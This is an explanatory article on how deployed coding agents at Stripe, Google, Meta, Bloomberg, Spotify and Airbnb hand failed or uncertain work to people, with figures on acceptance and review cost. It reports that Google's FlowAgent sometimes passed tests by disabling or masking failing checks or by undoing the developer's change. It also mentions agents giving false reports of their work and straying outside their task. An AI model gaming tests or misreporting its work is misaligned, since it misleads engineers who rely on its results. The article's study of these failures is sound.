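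Agents are poor at choosing when to ask. In 100 sessions each on deliberately incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so, on average, about halfway through. Newer models may time their questions better, but a harness can also set aside time for questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent can read the supplied files and question a simulated client, but can't write software until it has ended this phase. Reading first matters because some gaps become obvious only when the agent sees the code. The user must also be able to answer the questions, a condition that *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied alongside 700 underspecified software tasks.

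For repeated work, most of the answers belong in the instructions. In *Leverage Laws*, Loosmore (2026) argues that an agent needs a certain amount of information from people to succeed, and that whatever they leave out of the plan they have to supply later through interruptions or review. The formula assumes that the task succeeds, so it can't replace the inequality, but it shows why planning is so worthwhile in a migration. An hour spent on instructions for 1,000 files works out to 3.6 seconds per file.

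A single approval before an irreversible step works in much the same way. Suppose the agent prepares a database change, tests it on a copy, and then waits for an engineer to spend 2 minutes on the request. If 1% of runs are dangerous, L is 9,600 minutes, and the engineer catches bad commands at the testers' low rate, the approval still saves about 13 minutes per run. The request should come after the automatic checks, so that the engineer sees one finished change.

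Another mixed design lets the agent call for help after a set number of failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tried this on crafting tasks in a game. A higher limit reduced the time people spent, but on a hard task that time levelled off above zero because the agent lacked knowledge it could not gain by trying again. A very high limit would have left the agent failing almost every time. With a low limit, the agent may call for help when it could still recover. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents gave up after a temporary tool fault in 10 of 816 runs, although a repair was still possible. At 70 minutes per takeover, these early stops add just under a minute to the average run.

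A team could also start supervising only after something goes wrong. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control*, found that knowing about an agent's earlier errors improved predictions of later ones in two collections of agent logs. In their simulations, switching control between the human and the agent in response to recent errors worked better than leaving either in charge throughout. But they assumed that supervision makes errors less likely to spread, and they haven't tested the policy on real projects.

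Models can also do some of the supervising, which brings S close to zero. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five models that monitored other agents and could step in. For the best two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the damage prevented considerably outweighed the disruption from interruptions, and four of the five rarely raised false alarms. Gains in everyday coding have been smaller. *Wink* (2026) reports that automatic corrections during a run reduced engineers' interventions by 4.2% per session. If a model supervisor raised p from 0.80 to 0.90 in the migration example, human fallback would take an average of 7 minutes per file instead of 14. A human supervisor who raised p further to 0.95 would then save only 3.5 minutes of takeover time per file, which is barely enough to read the log.

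## How deployed systems hand failed tasks to people

Stripe, a payments company, runs unsupervised coding agents called Minions, and unfinished work goes back to the engineer who requested it. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part article from February 2026, describes the agents in enough detail to follow a task from the request to the merged change.

### A Minion run from request to merge

At Stripe, an engineer usually starts a Minions run by tagging the app in a Slack conversation about the change. The agent can read the whole conversation, and ordinary software fetches any linked pages before the agent begins. Stripe's systems also create a ticket when they detect a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and the ticket has a button that starts a run to fix it.

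Each run gets a "devbox", a cloud machine with Stripe's code and services already loaded. Stripe built devboxes for its human engineers long before coding agents existed, and it keeps a pool of them ready so that a new one is available within 10 seconds. The machine has no access to live services or real customer data, and by default the agent gets only a small selection of the company's nearly 500 internal tools. Any damage stays on one replaceable machine, so the agent can run commands without asking for approval.

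A program called a blueprint sets the order of the work. It mixes agent steps, such as "Implement task", with fixed steps that don't use a model, such as uploading the code or running the linters (programs that check for style violations and simple errors). The agent decides how to write the change, but it can't skip the linters.

The linters take less than five seconds, and the agent addresses any problems they find before the code leaves the devbox. The blueprint then sends the code to continuous integration (CI), the system that builds and tests every proposed change. CI selects the relevant tests from more than three million. Some failures have a ready-made fix, which the system applies. The agent gets one chance to repair the others. If tests still fail after the second round of CI, the code goes back to the engineer. Stripe set this limit because each round takes time and computing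 power, and it expects each further round to help less.

An engineer who is satisfied with the result opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the main code) and asks a colleague to review it. Otherwise, the engineer can send the agent more instructions or finish the job by hand. Stripe finds that even a partly wrong run is often a very good starting point.

Stripe lets its agents, called Minions, work unattended mainly because developer attention is one of its scarcest resources. An engineer can start several Minions at once, which helps most during on-call duty, when many small problems arrive together. Stripe also had little reason to build another supervised tool, since its engineers already use Cursor and Claude Code. Neither reason depends on unattended agents making fewer mistakes. According to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands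 of Pull Requests Weekly*, Minions do best on well-defined tasks such as configuration changes, dependency upgrades and minor refactoring.

### Why 1,300 merged changes is not a success rate

In February, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week in which Minions had written all the code, up from about 1,000 when the first part of the article appeared. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of runs. The rate would be about 87% if engineers started 1,500 runs a week, but about 26% if they started 5,000.

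Stripe's articles don't say how many runs there were, or how many came back to an engineer after the second round of CI. Port's *Inside the Software Factory*, a compilation of public information about such systems, lists only four kinds of published figure for Minions: pull requests per week, number of tools, size of the test collection, and the cap on CI rounds.

The count also leaves out runs that an engineer finished by hand, although some of those runs probably saved time. It may include tasks that took several sets of instructions, because such tasks can still end in a change with no human-written code. The weekly total can rise just because more engineers use the system.

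In late March, *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) still put the number of agent-written pull requests at roughly 1,300 a week. *Stripe Minions* (Gray, 2026), the summary of a talk on 6 May, refers to thousands a week. This is weak evidence of growth, because InfoQ's headline had already used "thousands" for 1,300.

### How much other systems left to people

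Airbnb's test migration is easier to assess because it started with a fixed list of files, and either the pipeline migrated each file or an engineer finished it. Covey-Brandt reports that most files of simple to medium complexity passed within 10 attempts. The team finished the last hundred or so by hand, after retrying many of them 50 to 100 times. Stripe allows far fewer attempts, but nobody at Airbnb was waiting for a particular file. The project took six weeks, compared with an original estimate of a year and a half of engineering time.

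Google's *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete published count for an agent in everyday use, FlowAgent. FlowAgent starts automatically when a developer's proposed change fails its tests, and it has up to 30 minutes and 100 tool calls to find a fix. If the tests then pass, it posts the fix beside the failure, where the developer can preview and apply it.

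| Stage | Number of changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% |
| FlowAgent found a fix that passed | 421,818 | 54% |
| FlowAgent posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% |
| The developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied about 10% of the fixes that FlowAgent posted, but this rate is a poor measure of how many were correct. Three experienced engineers examined FlowAgent's fixes for 195 failures and judged 67% to be correct. Nobody opened most of the fixes that weren't applied. Timing contributed, because FlowAgent took about 10 minutes to produce a typical successful fix, and a quarter of developers had edited their change within 7 minutes of the failure. Some developers also read a fix and typed it in themselves.

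The 54% figure, by contrast, overstates success, because a fix only had to pass the tests to count. Some fixes passed because the agent had set the test software to ignore the failing test, or had wrapped the check in code that hid its failure. Others undid the developer's change. Google is adding a step to reject fixes that remove tests or undo the change.

Meta's Engineering Agent does a similar job on code already in the main codebase. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent published 1,589 fixes between February and April 2025. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405. Of 100 comments the researchers analysed, 47 were about tests that were flaky or already fixed, so many of the unmerged fixes may have been unnecessary rather than wrong.

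*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes another Meta system, whose changes were accepted at very different rates depending on the type of task. One part of the system used a fixed sequence of steps, instead of a free-running agent, to correct problems that linters had found in WhatsApp's code. Engineers merged 83% of the changes that replaced an unsafe library in one language, but only 18% of those that corrected inconsistent annotations in another group of languages. Across all of WhatsCode's work, people merged the change with one click in 60% of cases and took it over and revised it in 40%. These shares add up to 100%, so they presumably exclude changes that nobody wanted.

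At Bloomberg, most of the unmerged changes got no answer. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) followed 2,333 pull requests from two migrations for at least two months each. The teams that owned the code merged 729. In a migration of Python packages, teams rejected the request in 51 repositories but later completed the migration themselves in 34 of them. The rejected changes may still have prompted the work or shown someone how to do it.

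Spotify's agent, Honk, also migrates code. Like Stripe, Spotify reports how many changes were merged but not out of how many. Its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) estimates that the agent saves 60% to 90% of the time needed to write the code by hand. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), if the work fails the formatting, build or test checks, the system opens no pull request and shows the user an error message.

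The table compares these systems.

| System | Checks before a person sees the work | Limit on attempts | Passed the checks | Accepted by people | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb test migration | Tests, style and types | Adjustable; 50 to 100 for many of the hardest files | 97% of about 3,500 files | Not reported | Engineers finished them in a week |
| Google FlowAgent | Tests | 30 minutes or 100 tool calls | 54% of attempts | 10% of posted fixes | Developers handled the failures themselves |
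| Meta Engineering Agent | Tests, static analysis, model judge | Caps on time and steps | 42% in an offline test | 25% of published fixes | 304 got no review; engineers reviewed 880 and didn't merge them |
| WhatsCode linter fixes | Linters, compiler, some tests | 5 rounds | Not reported | 9% to 100%, by type of fix | Not merged as written |
| Bloomberg, C++ | Data format, build, unit tests | 3 retries | Requests opened for about half of tasks | 34% of 2,039 | Mostly no decision |
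| Bloomberg, Python | Packaging rules, a brief start-up test | 3 retries | Not reported | 10.5% of 294 | Mostly no decision |
| Spotify Honk | Formatting, build, tests, model judge (later dropped) | 3 retries, by one outside account | Not reported | More than 1,500 merged, total unknown | User got an error message |

The acceptance figures aren't a valid basis for ranking the agents, because people had very different reasons to accept or ignore the work. A Google developer with a failing test has to do something about it that day, while a Bloomberg team could leave a low-priority migration alone for years.

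The table also leaves out tasks that never reached an agent. FlowAgent skipped 70% of the failing changes, including very large ones and those written by automated tools. DX's *How Google is accelerating code migrations with AI* summarises an older study of 39 migrations in which a model generated 74% of 595 code changes, some of which people adjusted. People wrote the other 26%, which is a failure rate only if a model tried all of those changes first.

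A later article in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes more of the work people had to do. The company needed to move about 1,800 data pipelines to new versions of two datasets. It dropped one of three pipeline frameworks from the automated migration because teams used it in too many different ways to cover in one prompt. For the other two, Honk produced 240 pull requests. Few of the repositories had automated tests, so Honk couldn't check its work, and the owning teams had to test each change by hand.

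Spotify estimates that the project saved 10 engineering weeks. That is also its estimate for doing the entire migration by hand, so the savings figure seems to leave out the time people spent on prompts, manual testing and the framework the agent didn't handle.

### How often people step in

The earlier finding that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes comes from a survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The survey collected 306 responses from people who build agents, and its main results are based on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. The systems covered 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services.

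Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, and 47% of them said their agent took fewer than five. Teams mostly chose these limits. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance, and teams said they gave up some capability to keep control.

People also did most of the checking. Among the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on human judgment, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of its verdicts. Two teams had experts check low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest, a sensible way to find silent failures without reading everything.

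The survey tells us more about how teams worked in 2025 than about how much agents can do alone. Respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and events, and each percentage is based on a few dozen answers. Coding was also an exception, because compilers and test suites gave agents fast feedback that most other fields lacked. FlowAgent averages 21 tool calls per run. Bloomberg's agents averaged about 13 turns on the C++ migration and 63 on the Python one, with no person involved until the end.

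Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which should be more reliable than asking their builders. Two 2026 studies cover part of the same subject. *Results-Actionability Gap* interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found them still moving from informal "vibe checks" towards systematic evaluation. *Beyond Automation* surveyed penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find security holes. Among those using language models, 69% said they had to intervene at key decision points, another 18% frequently or continuously, and 13% never. About three quarters substantially verified the output before acting on it. Penetration testing is much more open-ended than file migration, so these figures probably overstate how often an engineer would need to intervene in a migration.

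### What a useful handover contains

An engineer who takes over a failed run has to decide whether to continue the agent's work or delete it. This table lists the information that helps, using a test file from the running example:

| Part of the handover | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 8 of 10 tests pass; the style check hasn't run | Test software |
| Changes made | A line-by-line comparison with the old file, and a list of any other files the agent touched | Version control |
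| Attempts and evidence | Three attempts, with the error from each and a link to the full log | Harness |
| Reason for stopping | The run reached its limit, or the agent couldn't tell what an old test was meant to check | Harness for a limit, agent for a question |
| Way to resume or discard | One command that reruns the failed stage and another that deletes the agent's copy | Harness |

Airbnb's pipeline recorded much of each file's current status in a comment at the top, which listed the finished stages, the number of tests that passed and failed, and the checks still pending. Engineers could rerun all the files stuck at one stage with a single command. This helped the team find problems that many files shared, which would have been hard to see from a hundred separate error messages.

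Meta's Engineering Agent submits each fix with its test results, the original task and a link to its full log. Reviewers can use the log to check a surprising decision, but few would want to read one for every fix. FlowAgent therefore puts a summary of the failure's cause, at most five sentences long, above its fix. Three of the nine developers Ziftci and colleagues interviewed said the summary made the failure easy to understand, and one noted that it saved searching through the logs.

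A handover also has to make clear which parts the agent left undone on purpose. Spotify told Honk not to convert data fields that required a judgment about how a team used them. Honk left those fields unchanged and added a comment above each with a link to the migration guide for engineers. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system in which several agents migrate a whole repository, similarly limits its repair attempts and records which obligations remain unmet. Without such a record, an engineer could easily assume an untouched field needed no change.

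An agent's own account of its work is the least reliable part of a handover, as the false reports in *AgentSWE* showed. A harness can avoid relying on that account by taking the test results and list of changed files directly from the tools that produced them. At Bloomberg, a model writes each pull request description, but it works from the evidence of the migration and includes any warnings that remained after the automatic checks.

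People should be able to discard an agent's work as easily as they can resume it. At Stripe, an engineer can delete the agent's branch, its separate copy of the code, without affecting anyone else. Even a good draft can be misleading, so an engineer may want to read why the agent stopped before reading its code.

Partial work seems to help, at least sometimes. In 19 of the 100 comments on Meta's fixes, engineers found a partly correct solution useful. In one case, the agent had found the right part of the code but accepted two possible results where the test should have required one, and the engineer offered to finish the fix. These comments came from engineers who chose to give feedback. Timing engineers who start from the agent's draft against others who start from the original file would show how much time a handover saves.

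### The work that moves to reviewers

Unattended agents save the time people would spend writing code or watching an agent do it, but they produce more changes for people to review. Spotify's engineers now open 76% more pull requests, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. At Google, models generate about 75% of new code, up from about a quarter in October 2024, and engineers then review that code, according to Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

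Stripe's 1,300 changes a week would take 650 hours of people's time if the engineer who started each run and the colleague who reviewed it each spent 15 minutes on the change. That is equivalent to about 16 full-time engineers. Roughly half of that time is the colleague's review, which code written by a person would have needed too.

Rejected fixes add to review time. Meta's engineers reviewed about 3.2 fixes for each one they merged. If each review takes 10 minutes, they spend 32 minutes per merged fix, 22 of them on fixes that aren't merged. The agent would still save time if a typical fix took an engineer an hour, but not if it took 15 minutes. Review time cancels out when a team compares human fallback with supervision, as in the previous section, but not when it compares using an agent with leaving the task undone.

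Sometimes nobody suitable is available to review the work. Several Meta engineers said they didn't know the code well enough to review a fix, and asked colleagues to find someone who did. A fifth of the fixes never got a review. At Bloomberg, roughly 210 of the 294 Python pull requests received no decision. Corchero and colleagues conclude that generating the migrations was the easier part and the bottleneck was the time teams needed to review, test and deploy them.

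Bloomberg's two migrations suggest that better automatic checks reduce this burden. The C++ pipeline built each project and ran its tests before opening a pull request, and teams merged 34% of the pull requests. The Python pipeline could check only that a package was assembled correctly and would start, so a wrong dependency would show up only after the owning team had deployed the program. Teams merged 10.5% of those pull requests. However, the C++ projects were also much more alike, so a fix for one often worked for others, which may explain part of the difference.

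Adding a model judge may help less. Maddila and colleagues tested Meta's judge on 244 patches that engineers had labelled. The published figures imply that 57 of these were acceptable and that the judge passed 161, including 46 of the acceptable ones. (The paper's table and text label the two groups in opposite ways, and this calculation follows the text.) The judge therefore raised the share of acceptable patches only from 23% to 29%, and it rejected 11 acceptable ones. In live use, engineers merged 31.5% of the fixes they reviewed.

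Spotify's judge compared each change with the original instructions. It vetoed about a quarter of Honk's sessions, mostly because the agent had done something outside its task. The agent then corrected the problem about half the time. But Briefly's *QCon London 2026*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that Spotify later found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. Tech Trenches reports that Spotify had removed the judge by March. Some of the vetoes were probably mistakes, so the veto rate is a poor guide to how often Honk went wrong.

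*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that teams should hand all routine review to agents. It claims that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and on a larger scale than people can. People would still make decisions about architecture, critical security code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

The case for automatic review is strong for changes that are simple and easy to check. Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes over several years, the vast majority without a person looking at them. But most of those came from fixed scripts, and an agent can go wrong in ways that a script can't. FlowAgent's disabled tests would have reached the main code if Google had merged every fix that passed. An agent reviewer might have caught them, but Meta's judge missed most of the bad patches in its test,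 and maintainers would have turned down about half of the passing patches in METR's study. Those models are all old, so the case for automatic review is probably stronger than these results suggest, but it still needs evidence from current agents on live code.

Companies are trying to match the amount of review to the risk. Spotify merges safe changes automatically and directs people to the changes where their judgment matters most. Gray's talk also covers how risk and code ownership affect the review of Minions' work.

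In the running example, a team could have an engineer read every file where the agent had changed shared code or reduced the number of checks, plus 100 of the other migrated files chosen at random. If none of those 100 were wrong, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the files it hadn't read were wrong. At 10 minutes each, the sample would take about 17 hours to read, compared with more than 160 hours for all 1,000 files.
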